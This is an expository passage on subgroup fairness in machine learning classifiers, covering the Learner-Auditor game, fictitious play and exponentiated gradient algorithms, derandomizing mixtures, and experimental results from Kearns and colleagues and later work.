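Each player can find its best reply to the other's strategy by solving a cost-sensitive classification problem. Every person has a cost for each possible label, and the task is to find the rule in a given class with the lowest total cost. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) note in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that this is equivalent to ordinary classification with weighted examples, where the label to predict is the lower-cost one and the weight is the difference between the two costs.

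For the Learner, adding the same amount to both of a person's costs does not change which classifier is cheapest, so Kearns and colleagues set the cost of a negative label to zero for everyone. With n people in the sample, the cost of a positive label is:

- for a person whose true label is positive: −1/n
- for a person whose true label is negative: 1/n + (1/n) × sum over subgroups of [net penalty × (subgroup's share of all negatives − membership)]

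Membership is 1 if the person belongs to the subgroup and 0 otherwise. The net penalty is the subgroup's penalty weight for too few false positives minus its weight for too many. The first 1/n is the amount one mistake adds to the error rate. The remaining terms measure how one more false positive changes the penalties. It slightly raises the overall false positive rate, which affects the penalty for every penalized subgroup, and it also raises the rate of each subgroup the person belongs to.

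Suppose a sample has 1,000 people, 500 of whom have a negative true label, and a subgroup contains 125 of those negatives. The current classifier gives false positives to 10 of the 125 (8%) and to 90 of the other 375 (24%). The overall rate is 20%, so the subgroup has too few false positives. Its negatives make up 0.125 of the sample, and multiplying that by the gap of 0.12 gives a violation of 0.015. If this is the largest violation of any subgroup and it exceeds gamma, the Auditor puts a weight of C = 10 on the subgroup.

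The subgroup contains a quarter of the negatives, so the cost of a positive label is now 1/n + (10/n) × (0.25 − 1) = −6.5/n for a negative inside it and 1/n + (10/n) × 0.25 = 3.5/n for a negative outside it.

| Person | Cost of a positive label | Label to predict | Weight of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label positive | −1/n | positive | 1 |
| True label negative, inside the subgroup | −6.5/n | positive | 6.5 |
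| True label negative, outside the subgroup | 3.5/n | negative | 3.5 |

Direct counting gives the same answer. One more false positive inside the subgroup raises the subgroup's false positive rate to 8.8% and the overall rate to 20.2%, so the violation falls from 0.015 to 0.01425. The Learner gains ten times that reduction, or 0.0075, and loses 0.001 for the extra mistake, which leaves a net gain of 0.0065, or 6.5/n.

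The penalty therefore rewards the Learner for making mistakes about people in the subgroup. The reward for each such mistake is 6.5 times the reward for a correct positive label, and the reward for avoiding a mistake outside the subgroup is 3.5 times the reward for a correct positive label. Critics object to achieving parity this way because it worsens the treatment of a group that had few errors.

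The reply also overshoots. A Learner free to choose any labels would label everyone in the subgroup positive and everyone else correctly. The subgroup's false positive rate would rise to 100% against an overall rate of 25%, a violation of 0.094 in the opposite direction. The Auditor would then penalize the Learner for too many false positives in the subgroup, and the costs would reverse. Labeling a negative as positive would cost 8.5/n inside the subgroup and −1.5/n outside it, so the Learner could lower its total cost by mislabeling negatives outside the subgroup.

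If the Learner reacted only to the latest fine, it could swing back and forth forever. Averaging the fines over many rounds prevents this. Ten rounds of fines for too few false positives cancel ten rounds for too many, and the loss for a mistake returns to 1/n. In the example, mistakes inside the subgroup reduce the Learner's loss only when the net penalty exceeds 4/3, since 1 − 0.75 × 4/3 = 0. With C at 10 and no fines in the other direction, the Auditor reaches that threshold by fining the subgroup in about 13% of the rounds.

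The Auditor's reply is the search for the worst-treated subgroup. A rule over the protected attributes gives a "positive" label to the people it includes in the subgroup. Including someone with a positive true label costs nothing. To find a subgroup with too few false positives, the cost of including a person with a negative true label is

−(1/n) × (overall false positive rate − probability that the mixture labels this person positive)

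and the cost has the opposite sign in the search for a subgroup with too many. In the example, each of the 115 correctly labelled negatives in the subgroup costs −0.2/n and each of the 10 false positives costs 0.8/n. The total is −15/n, or −0.015, which is the violation with its sign reversed. The rule with the lowest total cost therefore picks out the subgroup with the largest violation. If the class contains the complement of every subgroup, one search covers both directions, since a subgroup has too few false positives exactly when its complement has too many. If the largest violation is below gamma, the Auditor imposes no fine.

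### Follow the Perturbed Leader

Kearns and colleagues assume two oracles, one that finds the classifier with the lowest loss and one that finds the subgroup rule with the lowest loss. They give two algorithms for reaching an equilibrium. The one with the stronger guarantee relies on regret, the difference between a player's total loss over all rounds and the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Freund and Schapire showed in 1996 that if both players have low regret per round, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium, with a tolerance ν no larger than the sum of the two per-round regrets.

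The Auditor has low regret because it plays a best response to the Learner's current strategy in every round. The Learner uses Kalai and Vempala's Follow the Perturbed Leader method, which adds random noise to the accumulated losses and then picks the classifier with the lowest total. The noise spreads the Learner's choice over many classifiers, so each new penalty from the Auditor changes the Learner's strategy only slightly.

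Each round runs as follows:

1. Add up all the Auditor's fines so far and work out each person's cost for a positive label.
2. Add a fresh random amount to every person's cost and ask the oracle for the cheapest classifier. Repeat this m times to get a sample of m classifiers that stands in for the Learner's strategy.
3. Ask the subgroup oracle for the subgroup that this sample treats worst. Put the full weight C on it if its violation exceeds gamma, and otherwise impose no fine.

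After T rounds, the algorithm picks m earlier rounds at random. For each, it repeats the noisy optimization once with fresh noise and keeps the resulting classifier. It outputs a randomized classifier that draws uniformly from those m classifiers.

Sampling is necessary because the Learner's strategy in each round is a distribution over a very large number of possible classifiers. Kearns and colleagues show that a sample of moderate size gives nearly the same payoff as the full distribution against every possible fine. Neither the sample size nor the bound on the Learner's regret depends on the number of possible classifiers. The regret bound depends instead on n, the number of people, because the costs are a list with one number per person. The regret per round is at most 2 × n^(1/4) × (1 + C)/√T.

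Theorem 4.2 combines these steps. Given the two oracles, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for any tolerance ν and failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a mixture whose error is at most OPT + ν and whose violations are at most γ plus a constant multiple of ν. Kearns and colleagues get this result by setting C to 1/ν, which turns the slack in Theorem 4.5 into ν + 2ν². The number of rounds grows in proportion to √n/ν⁴, and every round calls the oracle many times. In their follow-up experiments, they left this algorithm for future work.

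### Fictitious play

The algorithm they did run, and later released as GerryFair, uses fictitious play, a method that George Brown proposed around 1950 for solving games. Each player replies to the average of everything the opponent has done so far:

1. Start with any classifier and no fines.
2. In each round, average the fines from all earlier rounds, work out everyone's costs from that average, and ask the oracle for the cheapest classifier.
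3. In the same round, take an even mixture of all the earlier classifiers and ask the subgroup oracle for the subgroup it treats worst. Record a fine of weight C on that subgroup, or no fine if nothing exceeds gamma.
4. After the last round, return an even mixture of all the classifiers found.

Fictitious play uses no noise or sampling, so two runs from the same start give the same result, and each player needs only one reply per round. However, its convergence guarantee is weak. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies always approach an equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but her proof guarantees only an extremely slow rate. Researchers measure progress by the duality gap, the amount the two players could gain in total by switching to their best replies. The bound from Robinson's proof shrinks like t^(−1/(a + b − 2)), where t is the number of rounds and a and b are the numbers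 of options open to the players. With 100 options each, halving the bound takes 2^198 times as many rounds, a number with 60 digits, and the subgroup game has vastly more options.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why averaging works and gives an example of a better rate. If both players start with rock and then always play the best reply to the opponent's average so far, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. They keep switching moves, in ever longer runs, but the share of each move approaches one third. After 9 rounds the counts are 1, 3 and 5 and the duality gap is 0.44. After 900 rounds they are 280, 300 and 320 and the gap is 0.044. The gap shrank tenfold over a hundred times as many rounds, a rate of t^(−1/2).

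In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play always converges at least this fast. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, showed that it can converge much more slowly, but only when an adversary chooses between equally good replies for the players. Kearns and colleagues could therefore still write in 2018 that researchers conjectured fast convergence "under rather general circumstances".

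Later work refutes the conjecture even without ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten options per player in which the players face a tie in the first round but none afterwards, and the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no polynomial rate holds for all games, and checked the proof in the Lean proof assistant. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). In their game with 76 options per player, the gap shrinks like t^(−1/8), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

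These games are special constructions, and fictitious play may still converge quickly in the game between the Learner and the Auditor. Abernethy and colleagues mention families of games, including generalized versions of rock-paper-scissors, for which the t^(−1/2) rate holds. But a proof of fast convergence for subgroup fairness now has to use some special feature of the game between the Learner and the Auditor.

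A developer can also check convergence during training. In every round, fictitious play computes each player's best reply to the other's average strategy, and the difference between the payoffs of those two replies is the duality gap. With perfect oracles, the developer can use the measured gap as ν in Theorem 4.5, regardless of the convergence rate.

### One penalty weight per group

Agarwal and colleagues had already treated fair classification as a game, and Kearns and colleagues took their approach as a starting point. The main difference is how the Auditor works. In the 2018 reductions method, the Auditor keeps a score for every constraint. After each round it adds to the score in proportion to how far the latest classifier broke the constraint, or subtracts if the classifier met it with room to spare. It then converts the scores into penalty weights:

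weight of a constraint = B × exp(its score) / (1 + sum of exp(score) over all constraints)

B caps the total weight, as C does in the subgroup game. The exponential concentrates the weight on constraints that earlier classifiers have broken most persistently, which is why the method is called exponentiated gradient. The Learner replies to the current weights with a single oracle call. The algorithm stops once it has measured that neither player could gain more than ν, and it returns the average of the classifiers. With K constraints it needs at most

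4 × ρ² × B² × ln(K + 1)/ν²

rounds, where ρ limits how badly any single classifier can break a constraint. The error and the slack in the constraints obey the same bounds as in Theorem 4.5, with B in place of C.

The bound on the number of rounds grows slowly with the number of groups because K appears only inside a logarithm. Four groups defined by race and sex give eight constraints, and ln 9 is about 2.2. The 56 million conjunctions in the census data on public coverage give 112 million constraints, for which the logarithm is about 18.5, so the bound is only about eight times larger. But the Auditor would have to update 112 million scores in each round, and for linear subgroups over 18 attributes it could not list them all. Kearns and colleagues replace the list with an oracle call that returns the worst subgroup, so the algorithm stores at most t subgroups after t rounds.

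| Algorithm | What the Learner does each round | What the Auditor does each round | Convergence, given perfect oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the Perturbed Leader (Kearns and colleagues) | Finds cheapest classifiers under noisy accumulated costs | Fines the worst-treated subgroup | In polynomial time |
| Fictitious play (Kearns and colleagues) | Replies to the average of past fines | Replies to the average of past classifiers | Only in the limit |
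| Exponentiated gradient (Agarwal and colleagues) | Replies to the current penalty weights | Updates one weight per constraint | In a number of rounds that grows with ln K |

The two approaches also constrain different quantities. Agarwal and colleagues limit the gap without multiplying it by the group's share of the data. Their cost formula therefore divides each group's penalty weight by that share, so a penalty on a group that makes up 1% of the data changes its members' costs a hundred times as much as the same penalty spread over everyone. Researchers still widely use and extend their method. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class Classification Tasks* (2026) adapts it to decisions with more than two outcomes.

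### Where practice departs from the theorems

Theorem 4.2 and the convergence of fictitious play both depend on perfect oracles, which do not exist in practice. Theorem 4.5 holds for any approximate equilibrium, but without perfect oracles a developer cannot be sure of having reached one. Kearns and colleagues' implementation replaces both oracles with linear regression. One regression predicts each person's cost for a negative label, another predicts the cost for a positive label, and the rule assigns the label with the lower predicted cost. The cost of a negative label is always zero, so the rule labels a person positive when the predicted cost of a positive label is below zero. Regression minimizes the squared error of these predictions, not the total cost of the labels. The released code, Algowatch Project's *GerryFair*, lets a developer replace the Learner's linear regression with other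 standard learning methods.

A weak Learner raises the error rate, which a developer can see. A weak Auditor is harder to notice, because the Learner is not penalized for violations the Auditor misses. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up study that the violation their heuristic Auditor finds is only a lower bound on the true violation.

The experiments also differ from the theory in the cap on penalties, C. Theorem 4.2 requires C = 1/ν, so a tolerance ν of 0.005 requires C = 200, but Kearns and colleagues used C = 10 throughout their experiments. With C = 10, the slack in Theorem 4.5 is 0.1 even at an exact equilibrium. On Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict which communities have a high rate of violent crime, a classifier trained with no fairness constraint had a violation of about 0.026, so a guarantee of gamma + 0.1 is weaker than what that classifier already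 achieves.

The proof of Theorem 4.5 gives a sharper bound on the excess over gamma, (OPT − error + 2ν)/C. Always predicting low crime has an error of 0.30 and no violation on the same data, so OPT is at most 0.30. The lowest error that Kearns and colleagues reported was about 0.12. At an exact equilibrium, the excess is therefore at most about (0.30 − 0.12)/10 = 0.018. With gamma at 0.01, the violation is guaranteed to be at most about 0.028, which is still no improvement on 0.026.

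A somewhat larger cap would remove the slack. The classifier that always predicts low crime has no violations, so every bracket of the Lagrangian equals −gamma for it. Against a total penalty weight of W, its payoff is 0.30 − gamma × W. At the exact equilibrium of the game without a cap, no reply can bring the payoff below OPT, so W is at most (0.30 − OPT)/gamma. If gamma is 0.01 and OPT is at least 0.12, W is at most 18. A cap above 18 would therefore leave the Auditor all the weight it needs, and an exact equilibrium would satisfy the constraint in full. With a cap of 10, the same argument covers only gammas of about 0.018 or more.

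Kearns and colleagues call the cap C a "nuisance parameter" and report that larger values did not change their findings in any important way. This suggests the cap rarely mattered on their four data sets, but the theorem does not imply it. Raising C also weakens the bounds on the number of rounds, which grow with its square.

Packaged versions of the algorithm can depart further from the theory. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, runs it for ten rounds by default, with C = 10 and gamma = 0.01, whereas Kearns and colleagues ran it for thousands. By default, training also stops early if the Auditor finds no violation above gamma, which can happen either because the classifier is fair or because the search missed a violation.

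### Deploying a randomized classifier

All these algorithms return a mixture of classifiers. The theorems assume that a bank or court using the mixture draws a new classifier at random for each decision. A single classifier drawn at the start and applied to everyone may violate the constraint badly, because the constraint holds only for the average of the mixture. In practice, the system can compute the share of classifiers that label a person positive, say 70%, and give a positive label with that probability.

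Two applicants with identical records can therefore receive different decisions, and a rejected applicant who applies again the next day may succeed. The constraint limits how much the probabilities differ across subgroups, but there is no further reason to give someone who loses the draw. An institution that must explain its decisions may find this hard to accept.

A developer who wants a deterministic classifier has several options, all of which weaken the guarantee. The simplest is a majority vote. AIF360's prediction function does this by default, giving a positive label to anyone whose score in the averaged classifier passes 0.5. Suppose the mixture gives each negative example in one subgroup a 40% chance of a positive label, while in a second subgroup it always labels the same 40% of negative examples positive and never the rest. Both subgroups have a false positive rate of 40% under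 the random draw. Under a majority vote, the rate falls to zero in the first subgroup and stays at 40% in the second.

Another option is to train one last classifier on the costs implied by the final penalty weights. Agarwal and colleagues justify this by noting that an equilibrium mixture contains only classifiers that are best replies to the equilibrium weights. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses the same approach but warns that it may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the constraint, because several classifiers can be equally good replies. In the worked example, at a net penalty of 4/3, a false positive inside the subgroup adds nothing to the Learner's cost. A mixture can then give the subgroup exactly the rate that parity requires, while a single classifier may mislabel all of the subgroup's negatives or none of them. Agarwal and colleagues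 also try a grid of penalty weights and pick the best resulting classifier, but this is feasible only with very few groups. Statistical parity with four groups already requires a three-dimensional grid, which they consider too computationally demanding.

Other procedures search for a deterministic classifier that reproduces the mixture's overall rates. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that one such earlier construction typically gave similar people very different decisions, and studies how to avoid this. There may be no efficient general method. In *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) study the related task of training one predictor to do well on several populations at once, for which the best current algorithms also return mixtures. They prove that converting such a mixture into a single deterministic predictor is computationally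 hard, even when ordinary training is easy, but they identify a structural condition that makes efficient conversion possible.

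## The original experiments on four datasets

Kearns and colleagues had to test their algorithm because no theorem guarantees how it behaves once linear regression replaces both oracles. They presented the first test, on one data set, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. They released a study of four data sets in August and presented it in January 2019 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

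Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu also wanted to find out whether fairness gerrymandering happens in practice. If classifiers trained only for marginal fairness also treated subgroups fairly, there would be no need for a more complicated algorithm.

### Four small data sets

In every experiment the Learner chose linear classifiers over all the features, and the Auditor chose linear subgroups over the protected attributes alone. The constraint applied to false positive rates. Kearns and colleagues kept the penalty cap C at 10 and varied gamma, mostly between 0 and 0.03.

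| Data set | Records | Label to predict | Features | Protected attributes | Error of always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High rate of violent crime | 128 | 18 (race) | 0.30 |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 10 | 4 (race, income, age, gender) | 0.49 |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 14 | 3 (age, race, gender) | 0.50 |
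| Student | 396 | Course performance | 30 | 5 (age, gender, relationship, alcohol use) | 0.47 |

The Communities and Crime data set combines data from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police forces and FBI crime figures for 1995. Each record describes a town or other small community, and the 30% with the most violent crime are labelled positive. The protected attributes include the percentages of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents, the average incomes of different racial groups, the racial make-up of the police force and the share of residents who do not speak English well. Kearns and colleagues chose this data set because its many real-valued protected attributes define a very large number of subgroups.

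That makes it a demanding test of the search for subgroups, but only an indirect test of fairness to people. A false positive here is a low-crime town that the classifier labels high-crime. A subgroup is a set of towns, such as those with many black and few white residents. Each town counts once, regardless of its population. Equal false positive rates across such sets would not show that a classifier treats black and white individuals alike.

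The Law School and Adult data sets were originally much larger, with one label far more common than the other. Kearns and colleagues drew random samples with about equal numbers of each label, because it is hard to compare errors sensibly when nearly everyone has the same label. For Adult, this kept about 4% of the 48,842 records.

Balancing the labels also changes the scale of the violations. A false positive violation cannot exceed a quarter of the share of people whose true label is negative, so the maximum is about 0.125 when the labels are balanced and would be 0.025 if only one person in ten had a negative label. A violation measured on one of these samples therefore does not apply to the full data set.

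All the results are in-sample, so error and violations were measured on the same records used for training. Kearns and colleagues treated each data set as the whole population because they wanted to study the algorithm, and they left tests on fresh data for later work. The theory gives only a weak guarantee for new data. For Communities and Crime, the VC dimensions are 19 for the subgroups and 129 for the classifiers, so the bound on sampling error is roughly √(148/1,994), or 0.27, before constants, while the unconstrained classifier's violation is only about 0.026. Kearns and colleagues expect actual classifiers to generalize considerably better than the worst case, as classifiers usually do, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

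### Convergence

In each round, Kearns and colleagues recorded the error of the average of all the classifiers so far and the largest subgroup violation the Auditor could find. They judged convergence by whether plots of these two numbers flattened out.

On Law School, the plots flattened within thousands of rounds. A larger gamma generally gave a lower error and a higher violation, and the violation typically ended at the limit set by gamma, as the theory predicts. Kearns and colleagues describe Communities and Crime as similar. In one version of their first paper, however, they report that most of the error curves for that dataset had flattened by round 50,000, and most but not all had roughly converged by round 100,000.

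They also traced four runs on Communities and Crime, with gamma at 0.001, 0.005, 0.009 and 0.022. Each run started from the unconstrained classifier, with a low error and a large violation. The error jumped when the fines began, and in some rounds the error and the violation rose together. The runs were identical while the violation stayed above gamma, because the Auditor was fining the same subgroups in each. With the three smaller gammas, the run then settled into a long oscillation that Kearns and colleagues call a "border war". The Learner lowered its error until the violation rose above gamma, and the Auditor's next fines pushed the violation back below it.

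The run with gamma at 0.022 separated from the others at its second step. The early penalties drove its violation far below the limit, and the violation then rose slowly over many rounds while the error slowly fell. All four runs finished with violations close to their gammas, much closer than Theorem 4.5 guarantees, since with C at 10 the theorem allows a violation to exceed gamma by 0.1 or more. However, the measured violations are only those that the heuristic Auditor found.

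In a November 2017 draft, written before they introduced gamma, Kearns and colleagues used the cap C as the only control and tried values from 0 to 500. Smaller values gave faster convergence and a lower final error, because the Auditor could not penalize the Learner enough to enforce parity. In the 2018 experiments they used gamma as the control instead.

The algorithm did not converge on Adult. After about 180,000 rounds, its error was still oscillating over long stretches, the fairness violation was extremely noisy, especially at small values of gamma, and there was no clear relation between gamma and the error. The algorithm also converged less well on Student than on Law School and Communities and Crime. Kearns and colleagues presume that the imperfect heuristics are the cause.

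The Auditor appears to be one source of the noise, based on a rough calculation. By round 100,000, adding one more classifier changes the average by one part in 100,000, so no subgroup's violation can change by more than about 0.0000025 in a round. If the recorded violation changes by more than that from one round to the next, the Auditor must have found a worse subgroup in one of the two rounds and missed it in the other.

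### The cost in accuracy

Every round of every run yields a classifier with a measured error and fairness violation. Kearns and colleagues pooled these pairs across all rounds and all gammas and kept the Pareto frontier, the pairs that no other pair beats on both measures. Drawing the frontier does not require convergence, so they could do it even for Adult. When the algorithm fails to converge, they still regard it as a way to find useful compromises between accuracy and fairness.

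On Communities and Crime, the violation fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a subgroup whose low-crime towns make up 10% of the data, this cuts the largest possible gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

Multiplying a violation by the number of records gives the number of false positives that a subgroup has above or below what it would have at the overall rate. By this measure, the worst-treated subgroup was off by about 52 towns at the start and fewer than 10 at the end. The fairer classifier made about 80 more mistakes across the data set. Always predicting low crime has an error of 0.30, so the unconstrained classifier improves on that baseline by 18 percentage points and the fairer one by 14, which is a little over a fifth less improvement.

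Kearns and colleagues call such increases in error mild. That seems fair for this part of the frontier, but removing the remaining violation adds almost 6 more points of error, out of nearly 10 across the whole frontier. Kearns and colleagues leave the choice of a point on the frontier to experts and the people affected, since the right balance for online advertising may be wrong for criminal sentencing.

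The other data sets had differently shaped frontiers. On Law School, the curve was close to a straight line, so equal reductions in the violation lowered accuracy by about the same amount. On Adult and Student, some reductions lowered accuracy much more than others. Student had the narrowest range of errors, less than 2 points according to Kearns and colleagues, who also report that the algorithm brought its violation to zero with a 2-point increase in error. That increase is about 8 more errors among the 396 students.

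Building a frontier this way can make the algorithm look better than it is. A pair may have a low violation because the classifier is fair, or because the Auditor missed an unfairly treated subgroup in that round. On Adult the pool contains at least 180,000 pairs, and keeping only the best of them favours rounds where the Auditor did badly. A frontier drawn after checking each chosen classifier with a stronger auditor would be more convincing.

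All four frontiers also come from linear classifiers. Kearns and colleagues conjecture that a richer class of models would offer better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and suggest keeping the subgroups simple so that people can still understand who is in them.

### Training for marginal fairness alone

For comparison, Kearns and colleagues implemented a version of Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient algorithm, which imposes fairness constraints on a short list of groups. The algorithm needs discrete groups, so they split each protected attribute at its mean. On Communities and Crime, the 18 attributes gave 36 groups, such as towns with an above-average share of Hispanic residents and those with a below-average share. They then audited the resulting classifiers for violations across all linear subgroups, using the same heuristic Auditor as in training.

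Kearns and colleagues had already run such a test on Communities and Crime in the first paper. They trained a classifier to have approximately equal false positive rates across the 36 groups, and their Auditor then found a linear subgroup on which the classifier substantially violated the constraint.

The four-data-set study gave a more mixed picture:

| Data set | Subgroup violations after training for marginal fairness alone |
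|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Much larger than with subgroup training, and the difference grows quickly as the constraint tightens |
| Law School | Very close to those with subgroup training |
| Adult | Considerably larger than with subgroup training |
| Student | Larger than with subgroup training, and unrelated to how marginally fair the classifier is |

On every data set except Student, tightening the marginal constraint also reduced the subgroup violation, though by less than subgroup training did. On all four data sets, the first reductions in marginal unfairness reduced accuracy little or not at all. A developer who does nothing about fairness could therefore gain some fairness from marginal training, the simpler method, with almost no loss of accuracy.

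Kearns and colleagues argue that Law School's small number of protected attributes, four, does not explain why marginal fairness seemed to be enough there, since Adult has only three and still showed a large difference between the methods. They offer no other explanation, and four data sets are too few to tell how common such cases are.

On Student, the lowest subgroup violation that marginal training achieved was 0.002, with an error more than 3 points above that of the unconstrained classifier. Subgroup training left no detected violation and raised the error by 2 points. The data set has only 396 students, so this result is weak evidence for either method. A violation of 0.002 amounts to less than one false positive too many or too few, and one point of error is about four students.

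At a few points, marginal training produced a classifier slightly better on both error and subgroup violation than any on the subgroup frontier. This could not happen with perfect oracles, because subgroup fairness includes marginal fairness. Kearns and colleagues attribute it to the heuristics in both algorithms.

Splitting the attributes at their means may also have made marginal training look worse. A linear subgroup can be defined by any threshold on a single attribute, such as everyone over 60, while the marginal method protects only the groups above and below the average age. Some of the violations the Auditor found could therefore come from a different cutoff on one attribute rather than from the combinations of attributes that define gerrymandering. A comparison with marginal training on several age bands would separate the two effects. The results still show that a familiar and sensible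 way of checking fairness can overlook large disparities on real data.

### An exhaustive check on two attributes

Kearns and colleagues measure violations with the same heuristic that finds subgroups during training, so a classifier could look fairer than it is if the heuristic misses a subgroup with a larger violation.

To test for this, they ran an exhaustive audit alongside the usual algorithm on Communities and Crime, with only two protected attributes: the percentages of white and of black residents. They defined each subgroup by one weight for each attribute, and included a town if the weighted sum of its attributes was at least zero. Both weights ranged from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 400 subgroups, and in every round they calculated the fairness violation for each one. Gamma was zero, so the Auditor penalized any violation it found.

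At the start, the largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the 400 subgroups had violations above 0.02. The bias followed race closely. Towns with many white and few black residents had a higher false positive rate than average, meaning the classifier more often wrongly labelled them as violent, and towns with many black and few white residents had a lower one.

The early rounds overshot because the fines were large and there were few rounds to average over. By round 7 the bias had reversed, with higher false positive rates for mostly black towns, and by round 13 it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and by round 37 the violations were noticeably smaller across the subgroups. At round 1,301 every subgroup's violation was below 0.0028, a tenfold improvement on the starting maximum. A violation that small amounts to a difference of fewer than six towns in any of the 400 subgroups.

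This check provides the strongest evidence in the 2018 papers that training with a heuristic Auditor can reduce violations that the heuristic did not measure. It still covers few subgroups. Doubling both weights in a pair gives the same subgroup, so the 400 pairs describe only about 250 different subgroups. The cutoff is always zero, so the check leaves out subgroups such as towns with an exceptionally high percentage of black residents, regardless of their percentage of white residents.

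Two attributes are also much easier to search than 18. The same grid over 18 weights would have 20^18 points, more than 10^23, so nobody could repeat the exhaustive check on the full problem. Exact solvers offer another way to test the heuristic, and Němeček and colleagues report that theirs finds the most unfairly treated subgroup under statistical parity better than earlier methods. Algowatch Project's code release includes the data sets from the 2018 study, which could make such comparisons easier.

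## Later experiments that compare subgroup methods

Kearns and colleagues tested their classifiers only on the training records, and mostly with their own heuristic Auditor. Later researchers have trained models under subgroup constraints by other methods and tested them on records held out from training. Three research teams compared their methods with some version of the 2018 algorithm and reached different conclusions about it, partly because they used different versions and defined unfairness differently.

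### Training with an exact solver

Němeček and colleagues train classifiers with mixed-integer optimization, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For a linear classifier, the unknowns are a weight for each feature, a threshold, and a 0 or 1 for each person's assigned label. Inequalities tie the labels to the weights. The solver then looks for the lowest balanced error, which gives equal importance to the error rates among people with positive and negative true labels.

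A subgroup's violation is a weighted sum of people's labels, so the fairness condition for each subgroup is a single linear inequality. The solver adds an inequality only when a search finds that the current classifier breaks it. In the experiments, the search stopped at the first subgroup whose violation exceeded gamma, because one is enough to reject a classifier. Once the search proves that no subgroup's violation exceeds gamma, the classifier satisfies the constraint for the whole class of subgroups.

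This procedure has no penalty cap to loosen the constraint, and it returns a single classifier instead of a mixture. But exact solvers can handle only simple models and modest samples.

For the training experiment, Němeček and colleagues drew 20,000 people from each of their five California census data sets, trained on half of them and tested on the other half. They repeated this on five random samples. They constrained false positive rates with gamma at 0.01, except on Mobility, where they used 0.005 because even the unconstrained classifier passed at 0.01. Each run had a limit of four hours, with up to five minutes for each subgroup search. They gave GerryFair, the released code for the 2018 algorithm, 2,880 rounds, budgeting five seconds for each. They measured every classifier's violations over conjunctions with the exact search.

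| Method | Accuracy | Violation on training data | Violation on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, constrained on conjunctions | Modestly below the unconstrained classifier, sometimes by a negligible amount | At gamma, almost exactly | Slightly above gamma, mostly less than 1.5 times gamma |
| Solver, constrained on linear subgroups | Lower than with conjunctions, often equal to or better than GerryFair | Within gamma | Usually within gamma |
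| GerryFair | Clearly worse on Public Coverage | Above gamma on Public Coverage | Less reliable than the solver |

Exceeding gamma by half matters for some groups. If a group's members with a negative true label make up 10% of the data, a violation of 0.015 allows a gap of 15 percentage points in false positive rates, when the developer, by setting gamma to 0.01, meant to allow 10. But the excess in these experiments was mostly below 0.005, far smaller than the theoretical guarantee permits. For 18 yes-or-no attributes and a sample of 10,000, the 2025 bound for statistical parity lets the largest violation in the population exceed the largest in the sample by about 0.06.

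The linear constraint did better on held-out data because it is stricter than the test, which covers only conjunctions. GerryFair also trains on linear subgroups, so it had the same advantage, but on Public Coverage it still exceeded the limit on its own training data.

One possible reason is that 2,880 rounds were too few, since the 2018 algorithm needed tens of thousands to settle on Communities and Crime. Another is that GerryFair's Auditor missed subgroups, as it did when Němeček and colleagues ran it on fixed decisions and found larger violations with their own solver. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it shows that a developer with four hours and 10,000 training records could not rely on GerryFair to meet a gamma of 0.01.

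Němeček and colleagues also added a small penalty for every feature the classifier uses. On average this set 54% of the weights to zero, or 76% when they constrained linear subgroups, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. With linear subgroups, the penalty also often reduced fairness violations on held-out data, perhaps because a model with fewer nonzero weights is less likely to overfit.

The method worked less well with slightly richer models. In a preliminary test on a single random sample, the classifier was a set of up to three rules, each a conjunction of features, and the solver sometimes failed to find a good classifier in the time allowed. The method did well with only one rule, and in some cases accuracy rose after the fairness constraint was added.

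### One adversary for all the subgroups

Kim and colleagues designed DRAF (Doubly Regressing Adversarial learning for Fairness) for neural networks and for data with many tiny subgroups. The method leaves out cells below a minimum size, adds every group defined by one or two attributes, and tries to make the whole distribution of the model's scores the same inside and outside each group.

A common way to do this for one group is to train an adversary, a second model that predicts from a person's score whether they belong to the group. If the scores have the same distribution inside and outside the group, the adversary cannot do better than chance. Covering hundreds of groups this way would take hundreds of adversaries.

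DRAF needs only one adversary. DRAF describes each person by a list of numbers, one per chosen group, with +1 if the person belongs to the group and −1 if not. The adversary picks a weight for each group, which turns the list into a single number per person, and a function of the score. It succeeds to the extent that the function tracks the number. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the classifier to reduce its prediction loss plus a penalty for the adversary's success.

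If the adversary puts all its weight on one group, its success equals that group's gap. Its best result is therefore at least as large as the worst gap among the chosen groups, so a classifier that limits this result also limits every gap. On the Civil Comments data, almost all the weight was on a single group by the end of training. The adversary thus plays much the same part as the Auditor in the 2018 game. Like the Auditor, it may miss the worst group, because it searches by small gradient steps.

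Kim and colleagues trained small neural networks to satisfy statistical parity on four data sets, repeated each experiment on five random splits and tested on held-out records. One data set, Civil Comments, contains online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. For it, the network used a numerical summary of each comment produced by DistilBERT, a small language model. One baseline penalized gaps for one attribute at a time. The other, which they labelled GerryFair, penalized the worst-treated cell, with its gap weighted by size.

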